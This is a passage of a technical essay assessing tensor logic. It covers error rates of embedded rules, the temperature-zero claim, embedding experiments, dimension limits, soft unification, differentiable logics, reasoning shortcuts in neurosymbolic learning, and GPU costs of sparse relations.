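With random vectors of 256 dimensions, this sum has a standard deviation of 1/8, so the test at ½ fails about 3 times in 100,000. For a hub with 100 departures, the sum for a destination it doesn't serve has at least 100 such terms, and the failure rate is again about one in five. Flights that share neither city contribute only products of two small numbers, which matter if there are very many such flights.

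To embed a rule, Domingos replaces each relation with its embedded version:

```
EmbTwoLeg[i, k] = EmbFlight[i, j] EmbFlight[j, k]
```

In Datalog, the second flight has to leave from the city where the first one lands. The embedded rule replaces this condition with the dot product of the two cities' vectors. Suppose the only flights are from A to B and from C to D, so there is no way to connect from one to the other. If the other overlaps are negligible, the embedded rule gives the trip from A to D a score of B·C, which is close to 0 for random vectors. But if B·C is 0.8, the trip scores 0.8 even though it is impossible.

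### Errors in longer chains

An approximate rule adds an error that later rules can magnify, while exact rules add none of their own. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) derive a bound on the total error. If each of 20 steps adds an error of 0.0001 and no step magnifies earlier errors, the total is at most 0.002. If each step can make earlier errors 1.5 times as large, the bound is about 0.66, which is enough to cross a threshold at ½.

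Domingos proposes extracting the derived facts at regular intervals, thresholding them and embedding them again, after every rule if necessary. This stops small errors from growing, but later rules treat an error that crosses the threshold like any other fact. In the biblical genealogy that Shah and Zadrozny used, Abraham has 698 descendants, so falsely concluding that someone is his ancestor would make that person an ancestor of all 698. Finding all the ancestors took 74 rounds. The genealogy's 1,972 people form about 3.9 million ordered pairs, so at a failure rate of 3 in 10 million, testing every pair just once would produce about one error.

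A program that extracts its facts from vectors after applying each rule works much like an ordinary Datalog engine that encodes and decodes its data between steps. The vectors might save time or memory, but they contribute nothing to the reasoning.

### When the vectors are learned

Domingos is more interested in learned vectors. Training moves two objects closer together if the same conclusions tend to hold for both, and they then "borrow" conclusions from each other. This can produce a reasonable suggestion, such as landing at B and leaving from C when they are airports in the same city, but the same suggestion would be wrong if B and C were distant cities with similar timetables.

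The error calculation above doesn't apply to learned vectors. Random overlaps are as often negative as positive, so they largely cancel, while learned similarities can all have the same sign. Suppose a city outside a set of 100 has a dot product of 0.1 with every member. Its score is 10, whatever the number of dimensions. If the members have the same similarity to one another, each of them scores 10.9, so a threshold of ½ accepts the outside city as well as the members. Training can correct scores like these, but only for the examples it includes.

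### What happens at temperature zero

Domingos's solution applies a sigmoid with adjustable temperature, σ(x, T), to every equation. The Gram matrix lists the similarity of every pair of objects, and he states that setting T to 0 "effectively reduces the Gram matrix to the identity matrix". Each object then matches only itself, so the program would reason purely deductively.

The formula he gives doesn't do this. As T approaches 0, the sigmoid turns every positive number into 1, including the similarity of 0.8 between B and C. Subtracting a threshold first, here 0.9, gives the intended result:

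| T | B and C, as written | B and itself, as written | B and C, threshold 0.9 | B and itself, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.9997 | 0.99995 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

In the first two columns, lowering the temperature raises the program's confidence that B and C are the same city. Random vectors have the same problem. About half of all pairs have a positive dot product, so each of 14,541 objects would match about 7,270 others.

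The repaired equation is

```
Same[x, y] = σ(Emb[x, d] Emb[y, d] − θ, T)
```

where θ lies between 1 and the highest similarity of any two different objects. Such a value exists as long as no two objects have the same vector. The threshold of ½ that works for random vectors would still merge B and C. The program also has to apply the threshold to the similarities before using them in a rule. If it adds first, two near matches of 0.6 make 1.2, which passes any threshold below 1.

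Domingos may have had a threshold in mind. He uses one for sets, and on Machine Learning Street Talk he described the sigmoid at temperature zero as a step function that cleans up noise in the similarity matrix. But he didn't say where the step should be, and his 2026 manuscript, submitted to a journal, repeats the formula and the claim unchanged.

*Tensor Logic as a Unified Model for Symbolic and Continuous Reasoning*, a small demonstration project, uses the average score of all pairs as a threshold and subtracts it from each score. In its example with four people, the true statements that Alice is Bob's parent and that Bob is Charlie's parent then score 0.54 and 0.62. The false statement that Alice is Charlie's parent scores 0.29. All three scores are positive, so all three statements become true at temperature zero. This shows that the average doesn't always separate true statements from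 false ones.

Rocha and colleagues accept the temperature claim only under strict conditions. They restrict the result to Datalog and a fixed set of objects, and they point out that a Gram matrix equal to the identity requires exactly perpendicular vectors. A space with 256 dimensions has room for only 256 such vectors. Elsewhere they require only nearly perpendicular vectors. That isn't enough without a threshold, because lowering the temperature doesn't move the vectors apart, and a similarity of 0.01 also becomes 1.

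If the four existing city vectors are perpendicular and fill all four dimensions, adding a fifth city while keeping the results exact requires a fifth dimension. With random vectors, the programmer can draw another vector with the same number of dimensions, but this adds a little noise.

With the threshold in place, the program is sound at temperature zero. At that temperature, it is also identical to the original Datalog program, because multiplying by the identity matrix changes nothing. The similarities between objects learned in training therefore have no effect on the conclusions.

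Domingos therefore suggests a different temperature for each rule, with zero for mathematical truths and higher values for rules that accumulate weak evidence. This is a sensible way to mark which rules are exact, but it guarantees only the steps those rules perform. For example, a rule at temperature zero might let passengers board if they have a visa, while a rule at a higher temperature infers who has a visa from similar passengers. Someone without a visa could then board, even though the program applied the boarding rule correctly.

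### Shah and Zadrozny's experiments

Only two of Shah and Zadrozny's three experiments used embeddings. The other, on genealogy, applied exact operations to a Boolean matrix. Starting from 1,727 parent-child links, the program found 33,945 ancestor links in 74 rounds. The number of rounds roughly matches the 76 generations from Adam to Jesus in the Gospel of Luke.

Three checks tested whether the result contained every parent link, whether another round of forward chaining added anything, and whether anyone was their own ancestor. These checks would catch missing links but not every false one, because a set of links larger than the least fixpoint can also pass them. The genealogy is still sound because forward chaining adds only links that the rule implies.

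The second experiment used 489 capitals, countries and regions, each with a learned vector of 64 dimensions. The training data listed each capital's country and each country's region, but did not link any capital directly to a region. To find Tokyo's region, the program multiplied Tokyo's vector by a learned matrix for "is the capital of" and then by one for "is located in". It answered all seven test questions correctly, including one about King Edward Point in the Antarctic region.

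Guessing would almost never get all seven questions right, but seven is a small sample when the data contain 245 capitals. A method with a true accuracy of 65% would get all seven right about 5% of the time if the questions were chosen randomly. The test also didn't include a comparison with another method, and a single Datalog rule would answer all 245 questions exactly.

The third experiment, which is the most informative, used FB15k-237, a standard dataset with 14,541 entities, 237 relations and 272,115 training facts. Shah and Zadrozny built each relation's matrix using Domingos's sum of outer products and learned 256-dimensional vectors. For each test fact, they hid one of the two entities and had the program rank all the candidates. The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of scores that are 1 if the right answer comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on.

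They also tested two-step questions, using cases where one fact links a to b, another links b to c, and a third links a directly to c. They removed the direct facts from the training data and had the program find c by multiplying the matrices for the two steps.

| | Missing facts | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.307 | 0.335 |
| Right answer first | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| Right answer in top three | 33.7% | 36.9% |
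| Right answer in top ten | 47.7% | 52.2% |

For comparison, Shah and Zadrozny cite a score of about 0.29 on the missing-facts test for TransE, an early method that represents a relation as a shift from one vector to another. A later method, RotatE, scores 0.34, and the best recent system scores 0.478. Domingos's construction therefore works about as well as the older methods. Shah and Zadrozny say they wanted to validate the mathematics, not to set a record.

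The two-step results weaken the claim of soundness more. Both steps normally remain in the training data, so an exact join would find the right answer, possibly along with others. The vector method ranked the right answer first in only 24% of cases and outside the top ten in 48%. Shah and Zadrozny don't report how many answers an exact join would return or how other embedding methods do on these questions, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy was lost by using vectors.

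Neither experiment with embeddings tested deduction at temperature zero. The program ranked candidates but had no threshold for separating true ones from false ones. The second column is good evidence that combining learned matrices can produce useful guesses about facts missing from the data.

### How many dimensions correct answers need

Ranking is also less demanding than deduction, because it only has to score true answers above false ones within each question, while deduction needs one threshold that works for every question. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) defines the number of dimensions needed for each requirement separately.

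*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2025) proves limits for any model that scores an answer by a dot product, including Shah and Zadrozny's. Such a model needs at least n dimensions to represent every possible pattern of true and false facts about n objects. A model with 256 dimensions and 14,541 objects cannot reproduce some patterns, however much it is trained.

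A particular set of facts can need far fewer. If no question has more than c true answers, 2c + 1 dimensions are enough to give every true answer a positive score and every false one a negative score, however many objects there are. A polynomial shows how this is possible. Number the cities from 1 to 4 and give city t the vector (1, t, t²). For flights from A, use the vector (−5.25, 5, −1):

| City | t | −5.25 + 5t − t² |
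|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1.25 |
| B | 2 | 0.75 |
| C | 3 | 0.75 |
| D | 4 | −1.25 |

Only B and C get positive scores, as they should. For a hub with 100 destinations, 201 dimensions would be enough to avoid every error, while random vectors with 10,000 dimensions still leave a small risk of one. Carefully chosen vectors can therefore need far fewer dimensions than random ones.

This direct construction can require impractically large numbers, though. With 14,541 objects and 201 dimensions, its largest entry would have more than 800 digits. A usable system also needs a margin between the scores of true and false answers, or rounding errors will mix them up. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) gives a lower bound on the number of dimensions, and this bound increases with the margin. To represent every possible set of ten among 14,541 objects, 21 dimensions are enough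 if the margin can be arbitrarily small, but a margin of 0.1 requires at least 34.

The guarantee of 2c + 1 also assumes that the vector for each question can be chosen freely. Domingos computes it from the vectors of the objects, so his construction may need more dimensions. There is some evidence that the limit matters in practice. When Badreddine and colleagues replaced the final dot product with a nonlinear layer, rankings improved on large, dense sets of facts, and the layer needed far fewer extra parameters than adding dimensions would.

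### Making similarity a premise

Logic programmers can also use similar vectors through soft unification, which scores a match between two names by their embeddings instead of requiring the names to be identical. Neural theorem provers use soft unification, but Maene and De Raedt (2023) found in *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic* that the provers' scores can depend on how someone writes the program.

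Suppose white matches grey with a score of 0.5, grey matches black with 0.5, and white matches black with 0.25. These two programs are logically equivalent if both list the same three colours:

```
Program 1:   Equal(x, x) ← Colour(x)
Program 2:   Equal(white, white)   Equal(grey, grey)   Equal(black, black)
```

A neural theorem prover scores each derivation by its weakest match, then takes the highest score. For the question of whether white equals black, the first program gives 0.25. The second program, a logically equivalent rewrite of the first, gives 0.5 because it can match both colours with grey.

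Maene and De Raedt's alternative, DeepSoftLog, treats a match as an explicit fact with a probability. In the example with flights only from A to B and from C to D, the rule becomes

```
TwoLeg(x, z) ← Flight(x, y), Match(y, w), Flight(w, z)
```

If Match(B, C) has probability 0.8, so does the trip from A to D. The derivation also includes the program's assumption that B and C match. In any possible world where they don't, the program doesn't derive the trip. Maene and De Raedt call this "sound probabilistic semantics" in their slides. De Smet and De Raedt separate logic from belief in the same way in their definition of neurosymbolic AI, and they list DeepSoftLog as a system with Boolean logic.

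DeepSoftLog calculates the probability of a match as e^(−λ × distance), where the distance is the angle between two vectors and λ is a scaling factor. An object's distance from itself is 0, so it matches itself with probability 1. For any distance above 0, increasing λ moves the probability towards 0. For a dot product of 0.8, the probability is 0.53 if λ is 1 and 0.002 if λ is 10. In the limit, only objects at distance 0 match, which is the result Domingos wanted from temperature zero, and no separate threshold is needed.

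Allowing everything to match everything else creates a huge number of possible derivations, so programmers have to choose which terms to embed, and large programs may need approximations that keep only the best derivations. The probability can also be wrong, because a score of 0.8 for B and C comes from training and doesn't guarantee that 80% of such matches are correct.

### Soundness when errors are only improbable

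Datalog's soundness allows no exceptions, so a program that is wrong 3 times in 10 million isn't sound in that sense, though it can still have a useful guarantee. If the programmer draws the vectors at random, without regard to the facts, the size of the sets and the number of dimensions determine the error rate. Multiplying that rate by the number of tests gives an upper limit on the chance of any error. In his slides, Domingos promises a "bounded error probability" for running everything on compressed tensors, which is more accurate than "sound".

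The bound applies to the random draw of the vectors, not to each query. Once the vectors are fixed, a query that fails will fail every time, and getting an independent answer requires a new draw. Learned vectors have no comparable bound because training makes their overlaps depend on the facts.

A program can also use the vectors only to find candidates. On Machine Learning Street Talk, Domingos described starting at a high temperature, where the program explores by analogy, and lowering it until a deductive proof remains. The program could then check that proof against the original facts and rules. For a two-leg trip, it would look up both flights and confirm that the first lands where the second takes off. This check would keep false candidates from becoming false conclusions, as Lean does in AlphaProof. False candidates would still waste time, and the program could miss trips that the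 vector search didn't find.

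## Whether training by gradients preserves logical meaning

Gradient descent can't train a rule through a step function, whose slope is zero, so a trainable program needs smooth versions of "and", "or" and "not". These versions may break the laws of logic. Even if they don't, a network can learn to satisfy every rule and give the right answers while attaching the wrong meanings to its symbols.

### Turning a formula into a loss

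A differentiable logic is a language for writing formulas, with a translation of each formula into a function of real numbers. Gradient descent can then train a network to make the formula truer. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023) proposed a common language for such logics in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*. They write that people want these logics because training examples alone fail to teach most networks the properties that engineers would like to verify. A typical property is robustness, which means that small changes to an image produce only small changes in the output.

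Several differentiable logics, including Logic Tensor Networks, the system that Domingos contrasts with tensor logic, come from fuzzy logic, where truth values range from 0 to 1. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how such systems work with a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A neural network looks at a dashcam image and outputs a value for each concept, say 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". By default, Logic Tensor Networks use product logic, in which "a or b" has the value a + b − ab, which here is 0.92. If the right action is to stop, the rule has a truth value of 0.92 and the loss is 0.08.

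The slope of the truth value is 0.8 for "red light" and 0.1 for "pedestrian". Training therefore mostly strengthens "red light", which the network already scores higher, whether or not the image contains a red light.

### Three versions of "and"

Gödel logic defines "p and q" as the minimum of the two values, and product logic multiplies them. Łukasiewicz logic uses p + q − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The choice matters more as the number of statements grows:

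| | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven statements at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| The same, after one rises to 1 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.4 |
| Seven statements at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0 |
| The same, after one rises to 1 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0 |

The minimum gives the most natural value, 0.9, for the conjunction of seven statements that are each 0.9 true, while the product falls below ½. But the minimum works poorly for training, because raising one of them changes nothing while the others stay at 0.9. If three statements have the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, only the last one gets a gradient from the minimum. The product gives them slopes of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.45, so all three improve and the worst improves fastest. The Łukasiewicz conjunction gives no gradient once the statements are false enough.

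### Why no "and" has every desirable property

It would be convenient to have a smooth "and" that combines the good behaviour of the minimum with that of the product. Write f(p, q) for the value of "p and q". We would like f to have three properties:

- **Idempotence:** repeating a statement changes nothing, so f(p, p) = p.
- **Associativity:** grouping doesn't matter, so f(f(p, q), r) = f(p, f(q, r)).
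- **Responsiveness:** raising either argument raises the result. It is enough here to require positive slopes where the two arguments are equal.

No differentiable function has all three. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, credit this result to Varnai and Dimarogonas, who designed a differentiable logic for reinforcement learning and called responsiveness "shadow-lifting". For two arguments, the proof needs only the chain rule. Associativity and idempotence together give

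```
f(p, f(p, q)) = f(f(p, p), q) = f(p, q)
```

Let f₁ and f₂ be the slopes of f with respect to its first and second arguments. Differentiating both ends with respect to q gives

```
f₂(p, f(p, q)) · f₂(p, q) = f₂(p, q)
```

When q = p, both slopes on the left are f₂(p, p), because f(p, p) = p. The equation then becomes f₂(p, p)² = f₂(p, p), so f₂(p, p) is 0 or 1. By the same argument, f(f(p, q), q) = f(p, q) implies that f₁(p, p) is also 0 or 1.

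Responsiveness rules out 0, so both slopes are 1. But differentiating f(p, p) = p gives

```
f₁(p, p) + f₂(p, p) = 1
```

and 1 + 1 is 2, so no such function exists.

Dropping the responsiveness requirement doesn't help much. One slope can then be 1 and the other 0, as with the function f(p, q) = p, which ignores its second argument. But an "and" should also treat its arguments symmetrically, which would make both slopes ½ instead of 0 or 1. A symmetric "and" that is idempotent and associative therefore can't be differentiable where its arguments are equal, which is where the minimum has a kink.

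Tensor logic combines conditions by multiplication, which is associative and responsive but not idempotent. Repeating a condition therefore lowered a flight's strength from 0.9 to 0.81. The theorem implies that Domingos couldn't restore idempotence by choosing a different smooth operation without losing another property.

The proof assumes that the value of "p and q" depends only on the values of p and q. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to weighted model counting, which computes a formula's value by adding up the weights of the possible worlds where it is true. "p and p" is true in the same worlds as p, so the two get the same value.

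### What existing logics give up

In *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024) compared six differentiable logics using Coq, a program that checks proofs. They call a logic sound if every formula it assigns its value for "true" is true in ordinary logic, and every formula it assigns its value for "false" is false in ordinary logic.

| Logic | Idempotent | Associative | Responsive | Sound |
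|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel (minimum) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no | no |
| Yager | no | yes | no | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes | without "not" |
| STL | yes | no | yes | without "not" |

Łukasiewicz logic fails the soundness test. The 2024 paper's translation of comparisons gives "3 ≤ 1" a truth value of 0.5, because the statement is false but not by a large margin. The Łukasiewicz "or" adds the truth values of its arguments, up to a maximum of 1, so "3 ≤ 1 or 3 ≤ 1" comes out completely true. Yager logic is a family of logics with an adjustable parameter, and it includes Łukasiewicz logic as a special case.

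DL2 and STL come from machine learning and don't measure truth on a scale from 0 to 1. In DL2, 0 means true and a more negative number means a worse violation. Joining requirements with "and" adds their violations, so listing the same requirement twice doubles its influence on training.

STL is the logic that Varnai and Dimarogonas designed. Its values are positive for true and negative for false, and its "and" is a weighted average that leans towards the lowest value. With the weighting parameter set to 1, the values 1 and 2 combine to 1.27. Grouping then makes a difference:

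```
(1 and 1) and 2  =  1 and 2      =  1.27
1 and (1 and 2)  =  1 and 1.27   =  1.12
```

The formal definition of responsiveness requires positive slopes only where all the arguments are equal. Elsewhere, making a statement truer can lower the result. In STL, for example, combining 1 and 2 gives 1.27, but combining 1 and 3 gives 1.24.

The 2026 paper by Affeldt and colleagues extends the comparison to the algebraic laws and proof rules of each logic. They prove that STL's "and" approaches the minimum as the weighting parameter grows. In the limit it becomes associative but stops being responsive, so a programmer can use the parameter to trade one property for the other. They consider product logic and DL2 the most promising for combining good algebraic properties, useful gradients and a sound system of proof rules.

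Writing the proofs so that a computer could check them also exposed mistakes. Earlier work had assumed without proof that its translation of comparisons stayed between 0 and 1, but it didn't always. The original argument that STL is responsive had left out several cases. These are small repairs, but a compiler that turns safety requirements into training losses depends on such details.

### Training with one logic and verifying with another

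A defender of gradient training can reply that the smooth logic doesn't have to obey every law of logic, because it only has to guide training. An exact method can then check the trained network in ordinary true/false logic. Vehicle, a language for specifying the properties of neural networks, supports both steps by turning a single specification into a loss function for training and the input for a verifier.

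In the robustness example, suppose the output must not move by more than 0.1 when the image changes by a tiny amount. During training, the computer searches for the small change that moves the output most. If that change moves the output by 0.3, both DL2 and STL give the property the value −0.2, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the violation. If it moves the output by only 0.04, DL2 gives 0 and the property stops affecting the weights, while STL gives 0.06 and continues to reward a wider margin. The verifier then tries to prove, without using these values, that no permitted change moves the output by more than 0.1.

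This is a good answer to the theorem about "and". If the proof succeeds, it doesn't matter that the training loss counted a repeated requirement twice. If it fails, the engineers can train again, which is why Ślusarz and colleagues describe a loop between training and verification. The same approach would suit tensor logic, provided the verifier checks the final thresholded program and not the smooth one that gradient descent trained.

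Verification is hard in practice for large networks, and it can only establish properties that are defined in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. Robustness can be defined this way, using pixels and outputs that a verifier can calculate. Verifying that a car always stops for pedestrians also requires a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. According to Marconato and colleagues, such verification uses another trained network to supply the definition. If that network has learned the wrong concept, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't show that the car always stops for pedestrians.

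### Right answers from wrong symbols

A reasoning shortcut is a trained model that satisfies the rules and gives right answers but assigns wrong meanings to its concepts. It can arise when the training data label only the final answer and not what each symbol should mean.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give an example small enough to solve by hand. A network sees images of the handwritten digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, but only in pairs that add up to 3. It has to assign a number to each image so that an exact addition rule produces the right sum. The images of 0 and 3 appear together, as do those of 1 and 2, so the labels must satisfy

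```
label(0) + label(3) = 3
label(1) + label(2) = 3
```

There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four kinds of image, one each. Eight of them satisfy both equations:

| Image of 0 | Image of 1 | Image of 2 | Image of 3 | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | intended |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | shortcut |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | shortcut |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | shortcut |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | shortcut |
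| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | shortcut |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | shortcut |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | shortcut |

Eight more labelings work if the network can read different digits as the same number. For example, it could read both 0 and 1 as 0, and both 2 and 3 as 3.

All of these labelings give the right sum for every training pair, so the loss is the same for each, and more pairs of the same kind wouldn't change that. The mistake appears only in a new situation. For example, a network that has learned the fourth row labels a 0 and a 1 as 3 and 2, which the addition rule correctly adds to get 5.

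The self-driving car has the same problem. If the network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the car still stops for both. Marconato and colleagues describe how reusing this network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency could be dangerous. The new rule is sensible, but the ambulance would drive on when there are people in the road.

The slopes calculated earlier show how training can produce this confusion. Suppose an image contains a pedestrian and no red light, and the untrained network outputs 0.6 for "red light" and 0.3 for "pedestrian". The slope is 0.7 for the wrong concept and 0.4 for the right one. Training on the label "stop" therefore raises both values, but it raises the incorrect "red light" value more.

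### When shortcuts arise

The shortcuts in a task can be counted exactly, at least those that always translate a given combination of concepts in the same way. The count is the number of possible translations from true concepts to learned ones for which the rules still give the right label for every combination in the training data, minus 1 for the intended translation. Marconato and colleagues use this count to identify four influences on the number of shortcuts: the rules, the combinations of concepts in the data, the training loss, and the range of translations that the network can learn.

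The rules matter most when many combinations lead to the same label. For the car, three of the four combinations of "pedestrian" and "red light" mean "stop". Even if the training images include all four combinations, a flexible network can translate each of these three into any of the three. That gives 3³ = 27 possible translations, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts.

The network's design can greatly reduce the number of shortcuts. In the earlier task of saying whether two binary digits differ, a network that processes both digits together has 15 shortcuts. If it has to process each digit separately and in the same way, only one remains, the swap of 0 and 1 that came up in the dispute over independence.

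Addition is safer than this task for networks that read digits separately. Each pair of equal digits has a different sum (0 + 0 = 0, 1 + 1 = 2 and so on), so the sum determines the digit, whereas equal binary digits always get the label "same", whichever digit they are. But addition has this advantage only if the training data include pairs of equal digits, and the data in the example with four digits contain none.

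Switching to another neurosymbolic system doesn't remove these shortcuts. Systems that apply the same rules correctly to definite concepts have the same shortcuts of this kind, even if they treat uncertain concepts differently. That should include tensor logic, whose rules give the same results as Datalog when every input is 0 or 1. For probabilistic systems, if the count is zero, a network that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the intended concepts.

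### Finding them before and after training

Engineers can look for shortcuts before training, because the number of shortcuts depends only on the rules, the combinations in the data and the design of the network. A tool called countrss turns the task into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. Takemura and colleagues instead use a logic solver to search for an unintended one-to-one labeling, and prove that their method finds one whenever one exists.

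Checking only for pairs of symbols that can be swapped can miss shortcuts. Suppose there are three kinds of image, and the rules require each label to be one higher than the last, counting 0 as the number after 2. The labelings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy the rules. Swapping any two numbers breaks the rules, but shifting all three by one doesn't. Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is also coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

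After training, accuracy on the final labels does not show whether the network has learned the intended concepts. The most direct test is to compare its concepts with human labels for them on a sample of images. Without such labels, engineers can train several networks and compare their concepts. If one network labels pedestrians as red lights and another labels red lights as pedestrians, the disagreement shows which concepts the data do not determine. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

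A method called bears builds this idea into the system. It trains a small group of networks, usually five to ten, encourages them to find different solutions and averages their outputs. The average should give high confidence for green lights but show uncertainty between pedestrians and red lights. This doesn't remove the shortcut, but it makes the resulting ambiguity visible. It also answers part of that dispute over independence, because an average of several networks can represent uncertainty that a single network with independent outputs can't.

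### Which remedies work

In the example with four digits, each extra piece of information removes some of the eight labelings:

| Extra information | Labelings left |
|---|---|
| none | 8 |
| the product of each pair | 4 |
| which digit in each pair is larger | 2 |
| the product and which digit is larger | 1 |
| the label of 0 | 2 |
| the labels of 0 and 3 | 2 |
| the labels of 0 and 1 | 1 |

Two labels are enough if they are well chosen. Once 0 is labelled, labelling 3 adds no information because the sum already determines it. A second task can work as well as labels, but only if it distinguishes what the first one doesn't. Products don't determine the order of a pair because multiplication, like addition, gives the same result in either order.

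Published examples get such details wrong. When the training pairs are (4, 5) and (3, 2), a network could swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 without changing any sum or product, yet Marconato and colleagues say that sums and products together leave only the intended reading. Takemura and colleagues say at one point that a single label leaves four of the eight labelings, but a later example in the same paper correctly gives two. These errors are a good reason to count the remaining readings with a solver.

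Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tested a prototype-based remedy for realistic networks in *Right for the Right Reasons*. People label a few images of each concept. The network turns these images into embeddings, and their average becomes the concept's prototype. The closer a new image's embedding is to a prototype, the higher the probability the network gives that concept. For example, if 4 and 9 are the only options and the squared distances to their prototypes are 1 and 3, the probability of a 4 is 0.88. The rules still influence training, but the network can't easily give an image a meaning whose labeled examples look quite different.

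They measured success with the F1 score for concepts, which combines how many of the network's detections are correct with how many true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. The main test used pairs of handwritten digits with their sums, where only some combinations appear in training:

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Logic Tensor Networks | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
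| redrawing the image from its concepts | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| using all concepts about equally | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| these three remedies together | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The semantic loss in the last column uses the rules only during training. In principle, redrawing prevents labelings that give two digits the same number, since the number wouldn't determine which digit to draw, but it can't prevent labelings that swap the digits' numbers.

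Prototypes did very well here with only ten labelled images. The comparison favours them somewhat, because they had an example of every digit, while the third remedy had thousands of labels but for only two digits. A fairer comparison is with networks first trained on the same ten images and more than 150 altered copies. DeepProbLog scored 0.55 with this pretraining, so prototypes still made a large difference. On a second task with coloured shapes, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's score from 0.25 to 0.94, but pretraining alone raised it to 0.91. When one concept in that task had no labelled example, the score with prototypes fell to 0.65, and when two had none, it fell to 0.42.

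Real driving images were much harder. People annotated 126 images for 21 concepts, and DeepProbLog's score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16. Results varied so much between runs that even this improvement is uncertain. Prototypes made the network less likely to merge concepts, but a score of 0.16 means the network still gets most concepts wrong. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues list four remedies tried on this task, including direct concept labels, and none removed all the shortcuts.

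Concept labels are the most dependable remedy in simpler settings, but they can be expensive. A flexible network may learn the right concepts for the combinations that people have labelled and the wrong ones for the rest, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Large pretrained models could supply labels cheaply, but they also make mistakes. Measures of uncertainty, such as those from the bears method, can show which concepts are most worth labelling.

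Changing the rules is sometimes the easiest option. If engineers add the rule that a traffic light can't be red and green at once, the network is no longer allowed to report a red light for an image of a pedestrian next to a green light. But engineers can't add a rule to arithmetic to make digits easier to tell apart.

### What a readable derivation explains

Domingos wants AI systems to be transparent, and a derivation that a person can read seems to make them so. A system that relies on shortcuts has the wrong concepts, yet every step of its derivation is valid, and its answers may be as accurate as those of a system with the right concepts. Someone who needs only correct answers in familiar conditions may not care whether the concepts are right.

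The explanation can still be false. For example, the car might stop for a pedestrian but report a red light. People are likely to trust the report because a programmer named the symbol "red light", and in an ordinary logic program a symbol means what the programmer intended.

The flight network shows how this could happen in tensor logic. Suppose a neural network learns to read city names from photographs of tickets, and its only training signal is whether each pair of tickets makes a valid two-leg trip. B and C have the same connections, with flights from A and to D, so the network could swap their names without making any mistakes about trips. The program might then explain a trip from A to D by reporting a change at B when the traveller changed at C.

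None of this affects facts that a person supplies. If the flight table comes from the airline, the names in a derivation mean what they should. But Domingos's system learns every tensor that the programmer doesn't provide, and the rules may not determine what those tensors mean. Named concepts still have an advantage over the internal vectors of an ordinary network, because someone can test "red light" on a few hundred labelled images to see whether the name is accurate.

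## What merged systems cost in time and memory

Neural networks owe much of their success to graphics processors (GPUs), which multiply large arrays quickly. Writing a rule as a tensor equation doesn't automatically make it run as fast, because almost all the entries in the tensor for a typical relation are zero.

### Sparse relations on dense hardware

The larger dataset that Shah and Zadrozny used has 14,541 entities. A matrix of one relation between them has about 211 million cells and takes up 846 megabytes at four bytes per cell. If the relation holds 3,000 facts, a list of them takes up 24 kilobytes. Applying a rule like the one for two-leg trips to the full matrix takes about 3 trillion multiplications, nearly all of them by zero. A database join starts from the 3,000 facts. If each one connects to ten others, the join processes 30,000 matches.

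The list requires far less work, but GPUs do that work badly. A GPU runs thousands of threads in groups that execute the same instruction together, and it is fastest when neighbouring threads read neighbouring memory addresses. In a join, the matches can be anywhere in memory, and a thread that has to process a hub with thousands of flights delays the others in its group. *Automated Tensor-Relational Decomposition for Large-Scale Sparse Tensor Computation* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) puts the utilisation of an A100, a data-centre GPU, at around 0.1% for very sparse matrices, even with hand-tuned code.

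At that rate, skipping the zeros saves time only if more than 99.9% of the cells are zero, assuming the dense version runs at full speed. In the relation with 3,000 facts, only one cell in 70,000 holds a fact, so the sparse method would still be about 70 times faster. It would not save time on the matrix of four flights, where a quarter of the cells are filled.

### A database for the facts and a GPU for the vectors

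Domingos proposes two ways to scale up tensor logic, but gives no measurements for either. In the simpler one, a database engine handles the sparse tensors as relations and a GPU handles the dense ones. The database treats a whole dense block, such as an embedding, as a single entry.

Tang and colleagues built a system of this kind. In their notation, the database handles the indices in capital letters and fast numerical routines handle the rest. The step in which a graph neural network adds up its neighbours' features becomes

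```
Agg[N, d] = Neig(N, M) Z[M, d]
```

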